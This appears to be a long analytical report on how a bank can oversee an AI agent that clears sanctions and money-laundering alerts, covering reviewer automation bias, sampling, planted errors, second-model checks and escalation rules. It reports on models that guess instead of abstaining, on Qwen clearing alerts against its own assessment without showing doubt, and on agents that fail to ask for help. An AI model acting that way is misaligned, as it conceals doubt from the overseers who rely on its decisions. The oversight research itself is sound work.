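An AI agent with Gemma's error rates would clear one or two listed people a year at the example bank. Many people who accept such an agent want a person to catch those mistakes, either by approving each decision or by checking cleared alerts afterwards. That person would have to disagree once or twice a year with a system that is nearly always right.

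Few researchers have studied whether bank staff can supervise an AI that clears alerts. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems*, a literature review, finds that earlier studies mostly measured algorithms or legal compliance and neglected how analysts behave. The best experiments come from computer security and medicine.

### Security analysts and a planted mistake

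Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts emails that employees report as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The work resembles alert review because most of the reported emails are harmless, but the few that aren't can do a lot of damage. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the agent for Microsoft with 167 professional security analysts, who each judged 25 emails.

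Fifty-two analysts worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short reason for it, and knew that its "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time. Every queue included one malicious email that Bono had deliberately labelled harmless, with a plausible reason adapted from a harmless email. The analysts who saw the label missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those who worked without AI.

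The label also made them raise fewer false alarms. They flagged 14% of the emails that the agent had correctly called harmless, while the analysts without AI flagged 35%. So they may have read the emails about as well as the others but become more reluctant to contradict the agent.

Some of the gap might come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the AI first saw the emails it had labelled malicious, so they reached the planted mistake among the last 20 emails, while the other group's queue was in random order. Differences between the trial and a bank could matter more. A fifth of the emails in each queue were malicious, whereas one sanctions alert in a thousand is a true match, so a bank's analyst has even less reason to expect a mistake. But an analyst who worked with the same agent for a year might learn its weaknesses.

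Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't read the emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with it. Microsoft's product already closes those emails by itself. This saves a lot of time, but when the agent wrongly labelled a harmful email harmless, analysts who saw the label still caught the email 54% of the time. Analysts who never saw the label caught 83%, which is a good argument for hiding it.

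### Professionals, training and effort

The largest experiment in finance concerned discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the experiment, the professionals were as likely to follow an AI that wasn't programmed to be fair as one that was. This may overstate the problem for sanctions alerts, because discrimination often becomes visible only across many decisions, while the evidence that an alert was wrongly cleared is usually in one file.

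In the one experiment with AML staff, reported in Bagashvili's master's thesis *AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2025), 52 employees of a Georgian bank did four tasks, such as reviewing a contract in Slovak. They did two with an AI tool and two without. With the tool, they took less than half the time and were more accurate. The experiment included no deliberate AI mistakes, so it can't show whether staff supervising the tool would notice one.

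Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Doctors offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the rest. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

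Some evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers who had little reason to care about the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found West Point cadets less prone to automation bias than the general public. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), crime analysts often checked an AI's suggestions using their traditional methods. But Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar kind of task, with bonuses for accuracy and speed, and nearly half missed the planted email.

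Working conditions probably explain part of the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with an AI's help were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raises a similar concern about a Dutch welfare system, where caseworkers who depart from the software's advice may have to write a justification that quality staff then check. Nobody measured the effect there. A bank could avoid the problem by making analysts give a reason of the same length whether they approve or reject the AI's advice.

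### Written explanations

An agent built on a language model can explain every decision, but reading the explanations may not help a supervisor spot mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They didn't help people reject wrong advice, which people overrode 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance.

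References to sources can be even more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answers with citations and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the AI's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

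The physicians also judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the groups were based on the physicians' own judgments, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. The result still suggests a risk for banks, because an agent that wrongly clears an alert can cite a real passport and a real list entry.

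The best result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who received GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

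Most of that benefit doesn't seem to come from catching the AI's mistakes. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether or not they saw the step-by-step reasons. Those given a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time. The list may have looked thorough, and a clearance note that discusses three innocent explanations for the importer's cash might look thorough too.

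An AI can also give sound reasons for a wrong decision, as Qwen did in most of its misses in Huyut's test. It is safer to show the supervisor the two birth dates side by side before any explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to rely less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to rely on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to look at the evidence.

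### Whether analysts lose their skill

A supervisor also needs to know what a suspicious file looks like, and people who stop doing routine cases may forget. Two recent studies looked for this effect in doctors who used software that points out growths during colonoscopies, and the results conflict.

In Poland, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced the software, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that describes the study, notes that the season or a change in patients could explain the fall.

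Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used such software (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using it and 27.2% after, which is no clear change. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely for this group, but a smaller one is still possible.

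Both groups kept examining patients while they had the software. An analyst whose bank lets an agent clear alerts stops seeing most innocent customers, so the loss of skill could be greater. New analysts may have a bigger problem because they never learn what an ordinary alert looks like. The seven inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while they had the software, but once it was gone they weren't clearly better than when they started. So a bank shouldn't assume that recruits will learn the job by watching the agent do it.

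### Why escalated cases can't reveal misses

Many banks would have investigators review the cases the agent escalates and judge the agent by the results. With Gemma's error rates, investigators at the example bank would receive about 500 cases a year, 98 of them true matches. That is about one in five, which would look excellent to investigators after years of alerts that were almost all false.

Suppose an update then makes the agent miss 30 listed people instead of two. Investigators now receive about 470 cases with 70 true matches, or roughly one in seven. They might notice the fall, but it would look the same if fewer listed people had tried to use the bank. The 30 files that investigators would need to explain it are among the cleared alerts, which nobody reads. Huyut therefore recommends that banks draw their review samples from cleared alerts instead of escalated ones.

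Escalation can also change how people judge the cases they receive. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients who had trouble breathing. Wrong AI predictions cut the accuracy of their treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. When the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you", accuracy partly recovered, but the clinicians left more conditions untreated than they had without AI.

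When the AI gave no prediction, the clinicians may have assumed it had found nothing. An investigator could read an escalated alert the same way, but escalation in a bank usually suggests suspicion, so it might have the opposite effect. The clinicians also still saw the AI's predictions for the patient's other possible conditions, and a sanctions alert has no close equivalent to these.

### How many cleared alerts the bank would have to read

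If the agent escalates about 500 of the 100,000 alerts, it clears about 99,500. Suppose two of those are true matches and the bank rereads a random share $f$ of them. The chance that the sample leaves out one particular match is $1-f$, and the chance that it leaves out both is almost exactly $(1-f)^2$. The chance of including at least one is therefore:

$$P = 1-(1-f)^2$$

For a 1% sample, this is $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2%. A 95% chance requires $(1-f)^2 = 0.05$, so $f = 1-\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 78%. The table assumes ten minutes per alert.

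| Share of cleared alerts reread | Alerts | Hours a year | Chance of including a true match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 995 | 166 | 2% |
| 10% | 9,950 | 1,658 | 19% |
| 50% | 49,750 | 8,292 | 75% |
| 78% | About 77,300 | About 12,900 | 95% |

At 78%, the bank needs six or seven analysts to check an agent that replaced eight or nine.

Reviewers can miss a match that is in their sample. If they see the agent's verdict and catch 54% of its mistakes, as in Bono's trial, they have only a 79% chance of finding at least one of the two matches, even if they reread every cleared alert. If they don't see the verdict and catch 83%, rereading about 94% of the alerts gives them a 95% chance.

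A 1% sample also can't be relied on to reveal a serious failure. If the agent began clearing half of the 100 true matches, the sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of those 50 in a year.

Random sampling works much better for money-laundering alerts than for sanctions alerts, because suspicious cases are less rare. If 2% of the alerts an agent cleared should have led to a suspicious activity report, a random sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer would still have to recognise it, which is harder than comparing two birth dates to check a sanctions match.

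### Planting mistakes in the supervisor's queue

A bank can plant invented customers to test the agent, and it can also plant wrong recommendations, as Bono did, to test the supervisor. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways to show that oversight works. One is a checklist of items such as whether the supervisor is trained and has a stop button. The other is to observe whether supervisors detect and override bad decisions, which is what a bank needs to know.

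If the example bank planted one wrong "clear" recommendation each working day, it would have about 250 results a year. If supervisors caught half of them, the bank could be fairly confident that their true catch rate for mistakes of that kind was between 44% and 56%. The bank would need to log both the agent's recommendation and the analyst's decision, as advised in *Managing sanctions alert fatigue and strengthening level 1 compliance*, an article from SCCE, a compliance officers' association. The planted mistakes might also keep supervisors alert, since real ones are so rare.

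Planted cases test only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to include. If they all come from the same template, supervisors will learn to recognise them, and the catch rate will overstate how well supervisors catch real mistakes.

### Reading the riskiest clearances first

The bank can use the agent's mistakes on planted cases to choose which cleared alerts to reread. In Huyut's test, 11 of Gemma's 17 misses were mistakes about names, and the other six were about birth dates. Ordinary code can recheck every date, so people need to reread only the alerts that the agent cleared on the name alone.

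If 2,000 of the example bank's alerts are of that kind, rereading them would take 333 hours a year. If the agent's two misses follow the pattern in the test, there is about an 88% chance that those 2,000 alerts include at least one of them, compared with 4% for a random sample of the same size. But if the bank has as many customers with near-identical names as the test did, it would have about 17,600 such alerts, and rereading them would use up all the time that Gemma saved compared with the policy rule.

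A bank could also send an analyst every alert that its AI cleared when its searches returned no records. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that AI systems reviewing computer-security alerts often dismissed real attacks after retrieving no records at all.

The agent's stated confidence is a weaker guide because, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) points out, a model can be confident and wrong. Seeing that confidence can also mislead the reviewer. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who assessed loan applications relied more on the AI when it displayed high confidence. A bank may use confidence scores to select alerts for rereading, but it shouldn't show the scores to the people who reread them.

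Weighted samples overlook mistakes that have no known warning sign, so the bank should still read some alerts at random.

### A second model

A second model can reread all 99,500 cleared alerts, which people can't. If each model independently missed 2% of true matches, both would miss the same one about once in 2,500, or once every 25 years at the example bank.

Two language models are unlikely to be that independent. They may have learned from much of the same text, and both read the same policy and records. If a clerk mistyped the supplier's birth date, both may clear him. The bank can measure the overlap by running both models on planted cases and counting the ones both miss. It should also hide the first model's answer from the second, which might otherwise defer to it as people do.

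More checking also produces more false alarms. If Qwen reread everything Gemma cleared and raised false alarms at the rate in Huyut's test, it would refer up to 5,200 more innocent customers to investigators each year, or about 870 hours of work. That is still far less work than rereading the alerts by hand.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes AIDA, a system that builds in a challenge by giving AI models several roles in checking a security alert before dismissing it. On 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed far fewer attacks than five other approaches, but it still missed seven.

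*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examines whether disagreement between an AI agent and an ordinary fraud classifier can pick out cases for a person to review. The two work differently, so they may make fewer of the same mistakes than two language models would, but their disagreement can't reveal cases that both get wrong.

### Reviewing without the AI's answer

In a blind review, an analyst decides whether to clear or escalate an alert without seeing the agent's decision or reasons. The bank also has to mix escalated and planted alerts with the cleared ones, because an analyst who knows the agent cleared the whole batch already knows its decision on each alert.

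Blind review prevents the agent's answer from influencing the analyst and can reveal mistakes nobody anticipated. It is slow because the analyst has to do the whole check, and it doesn't help when the file itself is wrong or incomplete. It can also create many disagreements to settle. Bono's analysts flagged 35% of harmless emails when they worked alone. That rate should be much lower for sanctions alerts with clear birth dates, but perhaps not for the importer's cash deposits.

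If a bank wants a person to approve each high-risk clearance, it could have the analyst record a decision before seeing the agent's. The physicians in Chanda's study worked in that order and still abandoned some correct answers. The bank can guard against this by escalating the alert if either the analyst's first decision or the agent's decision was to escalate, even if the analyst later changes their mind.

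### Giving analysts alerts the agent hasn't touched

Finally, the bank can withhold some alerts from the agent and have its analysts take turns deciding them. If it withheld 5%, analysts would decide 20 alerts a day, which would take about 830 hours a year, less than half of one analyst's time. The analysts would keep seeing ordinary customers, and recruits could learn from these cases.

The bank could then run the agent on the same 5,000 alerts and examine every disagreement with the analysts. This would be a small, permanent version of the parallel processing that Hill and Davidson object to. It would show whether disagreements were becoming more common, for example after a new group of names was added to the sanctions list.

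Having analysts review 5,000 alerts a year would rarely reveal a miss, because those alerts would contain only about five true matches and the agent would probably catch them all. Five matches a year, shared among several analysts, are also too few to keep anyone in practice at recognising a listed person. The bank would have to add planted matches to this queue too.

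## When an AI agent should escalate a doubtful case

People who check an AI agent's clearances miss many of its mistakes, so a bank depends heavily on the agent to hand over the cases it shouldn't decide. The instruction "escalate when unsure" is too vague, because an agent could send investigators nearly every case or almost none, depending on whether it underestimates or overestimates its own accuracy.

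### Four kinds of doubt

*CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating companies' AI agents, lists situations in which an agent should stop, escalate or do less than it was asked, including conflicting sources, unclear policy and a lack of authority. These three and a fourth, missing facts, cover most of the doubts that arise at the example bank, and each calls for a different response.

**Missing facts.** Suppose the Turkish supplier's birth date is missing. The agent should search the bank's records and, if that fails, ask the importer for a copy of the supplier's passport. It should hold the payment in the meantime, because the date could show that the money is going to someone on a sanctions list. A missing phone number would be no reason to hold it. With a money-laundering alert, the cash is often already in the account, so there is no payment to hold, and the agent can ask for the forklift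 receipt while the account stays open.

If a supplier's passport and payment form give different birth dates, the agent should ask for another document rather than pick the date that lets it close the case. It should use an open question, because "Please confirm that the supplier wasn't born on 12 March 1971" would tell a sanctioned person which answer to avoid. If the new document doesn't explain the difference, the agent should send both dates to an investigator, and the payment should stay on hold.

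An agent should escalate a case when the bank's policy doesn't say how to handle it. For example, the supplier's identity card might give his birth date in the Islamic calendar, while the policy doesn't explain how to convert it or how large an error to allow. More documents wouldn't help, so whoever is responsible for the policy has to decide and add the answer to it. An agent that invented its own conversion rule would apply it to every similar customer without anyone's approval.

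An agent should escalate a decision that is beyond its authority, even when it has no doubt about the facts. If the supplier's passport number, birthplace and birth date all match the list entry, a person should still decide whether to freeze the money. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as office workers, checks whether they bring problems to the person who decides. It also checks whether they wait for permission when they already have the authority to act. An agent would make that mistake if it asked an investigator whether it may request a passport copy.

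### Search again or ask?

An agent that lacks a fact can keep searching for it or ask someone. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied this choice for several agents that share one busy manager. Let $h$ be the chance that the answer is somewhere in the records, and $a$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

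$$q(k) = \frac{h\,a\,(1-a)^k}{1-h+h(1-a)^k}$$

If $h$ and $a$ are both 50%, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If each search fails, the chances for the next three are about 17%, 10% and 6%, so the agent should soon stop searching and ask.

Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because it can do that work while it waits. The bank's agent could request the passport at once, compare the names in the meantime, and withdraw the request if it finds a copy in an old file. In their model, every answer is correct, but a bank's customer may lie.

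### The basic rule

Now suppose the agent has gathered what it can. Let $p$ be the chance that the alert is a true match, $L$ the cost of a miss and $r$ the cost of a review. Clearing the alert has an expected cost of $pL$. Escalating it costs $r$, if the reviewer always gets the answer right. The bank should therefore escalate when $pL > r$, or:

$$p > \frac{r}{L}$$

If a review costs \$50 and a miss costs \$500,000, a review is worth its cost when the chance of a true match is above 1 in 10,000. At the example bank, one alert in a thousand is a true match, so the average alert starts at ten times that threshold. The agent may clear an alert only if the evidence cuts the chance of a match at least tenfold, as a birth date 40 years away from the listed one probably does.

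The rule can also help decide which cleared alerts people should reread. An agent with Gemma's error rates would clear about 99,500 alerts a year, and one or two of them would be true matches, a rate of about 1 in 60,000. Having people reread them all would cost about \$5 million and prevent less than \$1 million in losses. But if the agent cleared 2,000 of those alerts on the name alone, and one of them was a true match, the rate in that group would be 1 in 2,000. Rereading that group would cost \$100,000 and prevent a \$500,000 loss.

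These conclusions depend on $L$, the cost of a miss, which nobody knows well. Apple paid \$466,912 for dealing with one sanctioned company, while Starling paid £29 million for wider failures. If a miss costs \$5 million, the threshold for escalation falls to 1 in 100,000, and people should reread even the average clearance.

Simpler rules are common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, has an agent escalate if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. Payments abroad are usually irreversible, so an agent that followed this rule literally would escalate all 400 of the example bank's daily alerts. The bank would have to exempt from the rule the classes of alert it has tested thoroughly.

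A bank could also set the wrong threshold by accepting a vendor's default. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) discusses models that return a probability and flag a case at 0.50 or above. If such a model gave every bad case 0.40 and every good case 0.10, a threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the default of 0.50 would miss every bad case. For the example bank, 0.50 is 5,000 times the threshold it should use.

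### Imperfect reviewers and limited time

A review is worth less if the reviewer might miss the match too. If reviewers catch a share $s$ of true matches, a review prevents an expected loss of $psL$, and the threshold becomes:

$$p > \frac{r}{sL}$$

In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who worked without AI caught 83% of the planted emails. A catch rate of 83% raises the escalation threshold from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8,300. Analysts who saw the AI's wrong label caught 54%, which raises the threshold to 1 in 5,400. Reviewers also block some innocent payments. If they block 1% of them, at a cost of \$1,000 each, the average cost of a review rises by \$10.

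A bank with careless reviewers would usually do better to give them more time, but this formula, taken alone, gives the bank a reason to send them fewer cases.

The bank often lacks time to review every case above the threshold. Suppose two analysts can review 96 cases a day and the agent finds 130. If all the cases take equally long and a miss would cost the same in each, the analysts should start with the most likely matches. Say the most likely match they don't have time to review has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a true match. Reviewing it would prevent an expected loss of \$250 for \$50, so the bank should pay for more hours. If the bank raised the threshold to fit its staff instead, it would repeat U.S. Bank's cap on alerts.

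Ranking cases one at a time can still produce the wrong order. Wang and colleagues proved that no such ranking is always best in their model, because each question the manager answers delays all the others. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for these delays cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. A bank might similarly review a suspicious account with a filing deadline tomorrow before a more likely sanctions match whose payment is on hold.

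### Why a small test can't establish such a low risk

Suppose the agent reports that it is 99.99% sure an alert is harmless. To check this directly, investigators would have to reread about 30,000 alerts that the agent cleared with that confidence, which would take 5,000 hours. If they found no true match, the bank could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 such alerts are true matches.

Planting known matches among the alerts is a quicker way to test an agent's clearances. If one alert in a thousand is a true match and the agent misses fewer than 10% of true matches, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its clearances are wrong. The agent could demonstrate that miss rate by catching all of 30 planted matches.

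But that only covers the average alert, and doubtful alerts are riskier. Suppose that among alerts with a similar name and a compatible birth date, 1 in 50 is a true match. To stay within the threshold, the agent has to miss fewer than 1 in 200 of these matches, and to show that it does, the bank would need to test it on about 600 planted cases of this kind without a miss. In Huyut's test, 138 listed people with Turkish spellings of Arabic names raised an alert under fuzzy matching. A model that caught all 138 could still have a true miss rate of about 2%, which would make about 1 in 2,300 of its clearances of doubtful alerts wrong, more than four times the threshold.

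General benchmarks don't fill the gap. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tests "decision models", which give a probability for each possible answer. A business typically acts on the answer if the probability is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a person or a stronger model. If a model gives its chosen answer a probability of $p$, and $c$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, its score is:

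$$50 \times \left(1 + c - (p-c)^2\right)$$

This score rewards a model for being confident when it is right and hesitant when it is wrong. It equals the average payoff across all thresholds from 0 to 1. Thresholds above 99.99% make up one ten-thousandth of that range, so a model could perform very badly there and its score would barely fall.

The same tests show how easily some models' answers change. Artificial Analysis reordered the options, swapped labels or negated yes/no questions. The model Clef kept the same answer across all versions of a question only 67% of the time, while Mammoth 27B did so 99% of the time, partly because it often declined to answer. If reordering the options changes a model's decision, the bank can't rely on the model's probabilities to four decimal places.

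### The objection that a legal duty is not a price

A compliance officer could object to the whole calculation. The law forbids a bank to pay a blocked person, and paying \$500,000 doesn't make it legal. A written policy of accepting a 1 in 10,000 risk would also look bad after a miss.

In practice every bank accepts some risk, since a name filter with any threshold lets some listed people through. But the objection does show where the formula fails. If a customer has a listed person's very common name and no birth date on file, the chance of a match might be 1 in 20,000. An agent following the formula would clear the customer even though the policy doesn't allow it.

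The bank should therefore apply its legal duties and written policy first, and escalate every alert they don't allow the agent to clear. It can then use the formula to decide which of the remaining alerts a person should also read, so the formula can only add reviews. Legal duties also come first when the bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), because it must report suspected money laundering even if the report costs more than any likely fine.

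*READY or Not* (2026) offers another way to treat reliability as a requirement. It starts with a reliability target for people and AI working together, then compares oversight policies to find the cheapest one that meets it. A target fits a legal duty better than a price on errors does, and it can account for harm to victims of crime as well as the bank's losses. Someone still has to choose the target, and a target of no misses would mean stopping every payment.

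### How often leading models guess

An agent can follow an escalation rule only if it recognises when it is in doubt. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), when OpenAI's models didn't know the answer to a factual question, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

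A more knowledgeable model can be less safe. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, about 10 points more than Argon. But out of 100 questions, Carbon would give about five wrong answers and Argon about two, because Argon declined to answer about half.

These questions test what a model remembers, while the bank's agent can read the customer's file. A model that guesses when it can't recall a fact may not guess when a birth date is missing, but the bank should check by removing birth dates from files and counting how often the agent still clears them.

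Training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining when a question can't be answered reliably. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions that had no known answer, left out necessary details or rested on false assumptions. Reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. Careful instructions helped but didn't solve the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often have internal signals that a problem can't be solved, but answer it anyway.

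More recently, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models abstained better when training rewarded them for reasoning efficiently.

### Agents that don't ask for help

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to an agent's daily work. The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. Of these gaps, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. The agents could ask a simulated colleague, which supplied a fact only when asked about it.

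The models completed 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the facts, but 4% to 24% when they had to work out what to ask. OpenAI's models rarely asked questions before starting work. Google's models asked more on the database tasks, but many of their questions were too broad to get an answer. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so current agents may ask more often. The tasks were also stricter than most alerts, because a model failed if it left even one gap unresolved.

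Agents seem to discover most gaps only once they start working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A bank that tests its agent on short summaries of alerts could therefore misjudge when the agent will escalate.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards for finding gaps and asking relevant questions. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

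AI developers publish general rules for doubtful cases. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says it is much better for Claude to report that it can't do a task than to bypass a safeguard. It also advises Claude to consider pausing for a person's approval just before a destructive action. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and tells its models to express uncertainty when it matters.

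A bank can build on these rules, but they mostly help when the model detects that it cannot resolve a case. When Qwen cleared alerts against its own assessment in Huyut's test, its output showed no sign of doubt that could have triggered an escalation.

### Learning to defer

Developers can train a separate system to predict whether the model or a person is more likely to get a case right, rather than rely on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. Researchers call this learning to defer. The system learns from past cases, including experts' decisions on them.

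Such a system has to account for changes in the experts, who may get tired, gain experience or leave, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem. Analysts' time matters too, and *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in instant payments where only a limited number of analysts can step in.

Such a system has little to learn from in sanctions alerts because true matches are rare. An analyst who sees 10 true matches a year and misses one might have a real miss rate of 2% or 30%. The bank could estimate this rate better by planting test cases. Past decisions are also a poor guide to the correct answer if the analysts all made the same mistakes, as NatWest's investigators did.

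### One ambiguous alert, step by step

Huyut suggests leaving dates to a fixed rule and names to a language model. A bank could build that into the following design, shown here with the Turkish supplier's alert:

1. Ordinary code compares the dates. It finds that the day and month may be swapped, which the policy treats as a minor discrepancy, so the date can't clear the supplier.
2. The model receives only the supplier's name and the names and aliases on the list entry. It classes the name as the same, a variant or different, recommends whether the name alone justifies clearing the alert, and gives a reason. Here it should answer "variant" and "no".
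3. Code compares the model's assessment with its recommendation. If the model had answered "variant" but recommended clearing, the code would escalate the alert.
4. If the model's reply is unreadable, incomplete or late, the code escalates the alert.
5. Code applies the policy, which allows a clearance only if the dates conflict or the name is different. Neither is true, so the bank holds the payment and the alert goes to level 2.

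Huyut's results give a rough idea of what this might achieve. After the correction for faulty customers, the models missed between 17 and 24 of 1,097 listed people. If the date rule and the consistency check had prevented every miss of the kinds they target, and the models had judged the names as before, DeepSeek's model would have missed three people, Qwen one and Gemma 11. Gemma's figure is higher because most of its misses were mistakes about names.

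This estimate is optimistic because it is based on the same mistakes that prompted the design. Huyut ran the date rule alone and escalated unreadable replies, but didn't test the combination or the consistency check. A model given only names might also classify them differently. Nobody has tested the design on real customers, whose birth dates may be wrong in ways the date rule can't detect.

The remaining danger is that the model clears a customer based on the name alone. Huyut would allow this only if the model is confident and the customer's name isn't close to a transliteration of the listed one, but this rule is also untested. Until tests support it, the bank could send every case that depends on the name alone to a person, though it would lose much of the time the model saves.

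Escalating unreadable replies is safe but can create a lot of work for investigators. In Huyut's pilot, about 4% of the replies from DeepSeek's model were unreadable, which would mean about 4,000 extra escalations a year at the example bank. Another model, GLM-5.3, often used up its whole text allowance on hidden reasoning. About 41% of its replies were unreadable, and Huyut dropped it. A bank should count unreadable replies every day, because a sudden rise after an update could overwhelm its investigators.

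### What the investigator receives

When an AI agent escalates a case, it should pass on its work so that the investigator doesn't have to start again. Torres and colleagues had their money-laundering system list separately the evidence for its recommendation, the evidence against it and the evidence that was missing. The system also had to suggest next steps, such as requesting information, checking related accounts or looking further back in time.

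For the supplier, the similar name, the same birth year and the swapped day and month suggest a match, while the different dates, as written, count against one. The birthplace is missing, so the obvious next step is to ask for it. The agent should also state which kind of doubt led it to escalate, so that whoever can change the policy receives cases that reveal a gap in it, but not cases that are only missing a passport.

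### Deadlines and secrecy

Escalating a case doesn't pause the bank's deadlines for reporting to the authorities, including the usual 30 days for filing a SAR. An AI agent may find grounds for suspicion much earlier than an analyst would. Suppose it notes on the first day that the importer's deposits have no apparent lawful purpose, and an investigator opens the case 25 days later. It isn't clear whether the agent's note counts as a review that starts the 30 days. A cautious bank would assume that it does, which leaves the investigator five days. The case system should keep the original date when the case moves to another team.

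The agent also has to obey the rules against warning the customer. It can request documents with standard wording that a compliance officer has approved, and the bank can send the same request to some customers who aren't under suspicion. If the bank also uses AI to answer customers' questions, that system shouldn't have access to the case notes, because it might break the law by telling a customer the real reason a payment is late.

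Secrecy rules can limit what a business does as well as what it tells customers. According to *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), an insurer can't refuse a claim purely because it suspects money laundering, since the refusal could tip off the customer. It can refuse if it also suspects insurance fraud. An AI agent that automatically rejected every suspicious claim could therefore break the rules even when its suspicions were correct.

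Holding a payment for a sanctions check gives less away, because banks hold many innocent payments for the same reason.

### A route the business side can't close

Escalation fails if the case goes to someone who wants it dropped. The sales manager who looks after the importer may have useful information and should be able to add it to the file, but not to close the case, reassign it, change its priority or edit the agent's instructions. Only a named compliance employee should be able to close the case, and only with a written reason.

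The compliance department can also obstruct escalation. TD Bank's investigations unit, for example, told branches to stop repeatedly reporting the same people. An agent should keep attaching new alerts to the open case, even if the investigators would prefer not to receive them.

A few cases need a second escalation route. If an alert involves a senior manager, or a team repeatedly closes cases on the same customer, the agent could also send a copy to internal audit. The bank should decide in advance what triggers the copy, because auditors would soon ignore an agent that contacted them whenever it disagreed with an investigator.

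### When the queue grows too long

If the agent escalates 130 cases a day to analysts who can review 96, the backlog reaches about 8,500 cases after a year, and a new case waits about four months. By then the bank is missing its SAR deadlines, innocent suppliers have given up on being paid, and analysts have started to skim the cases.

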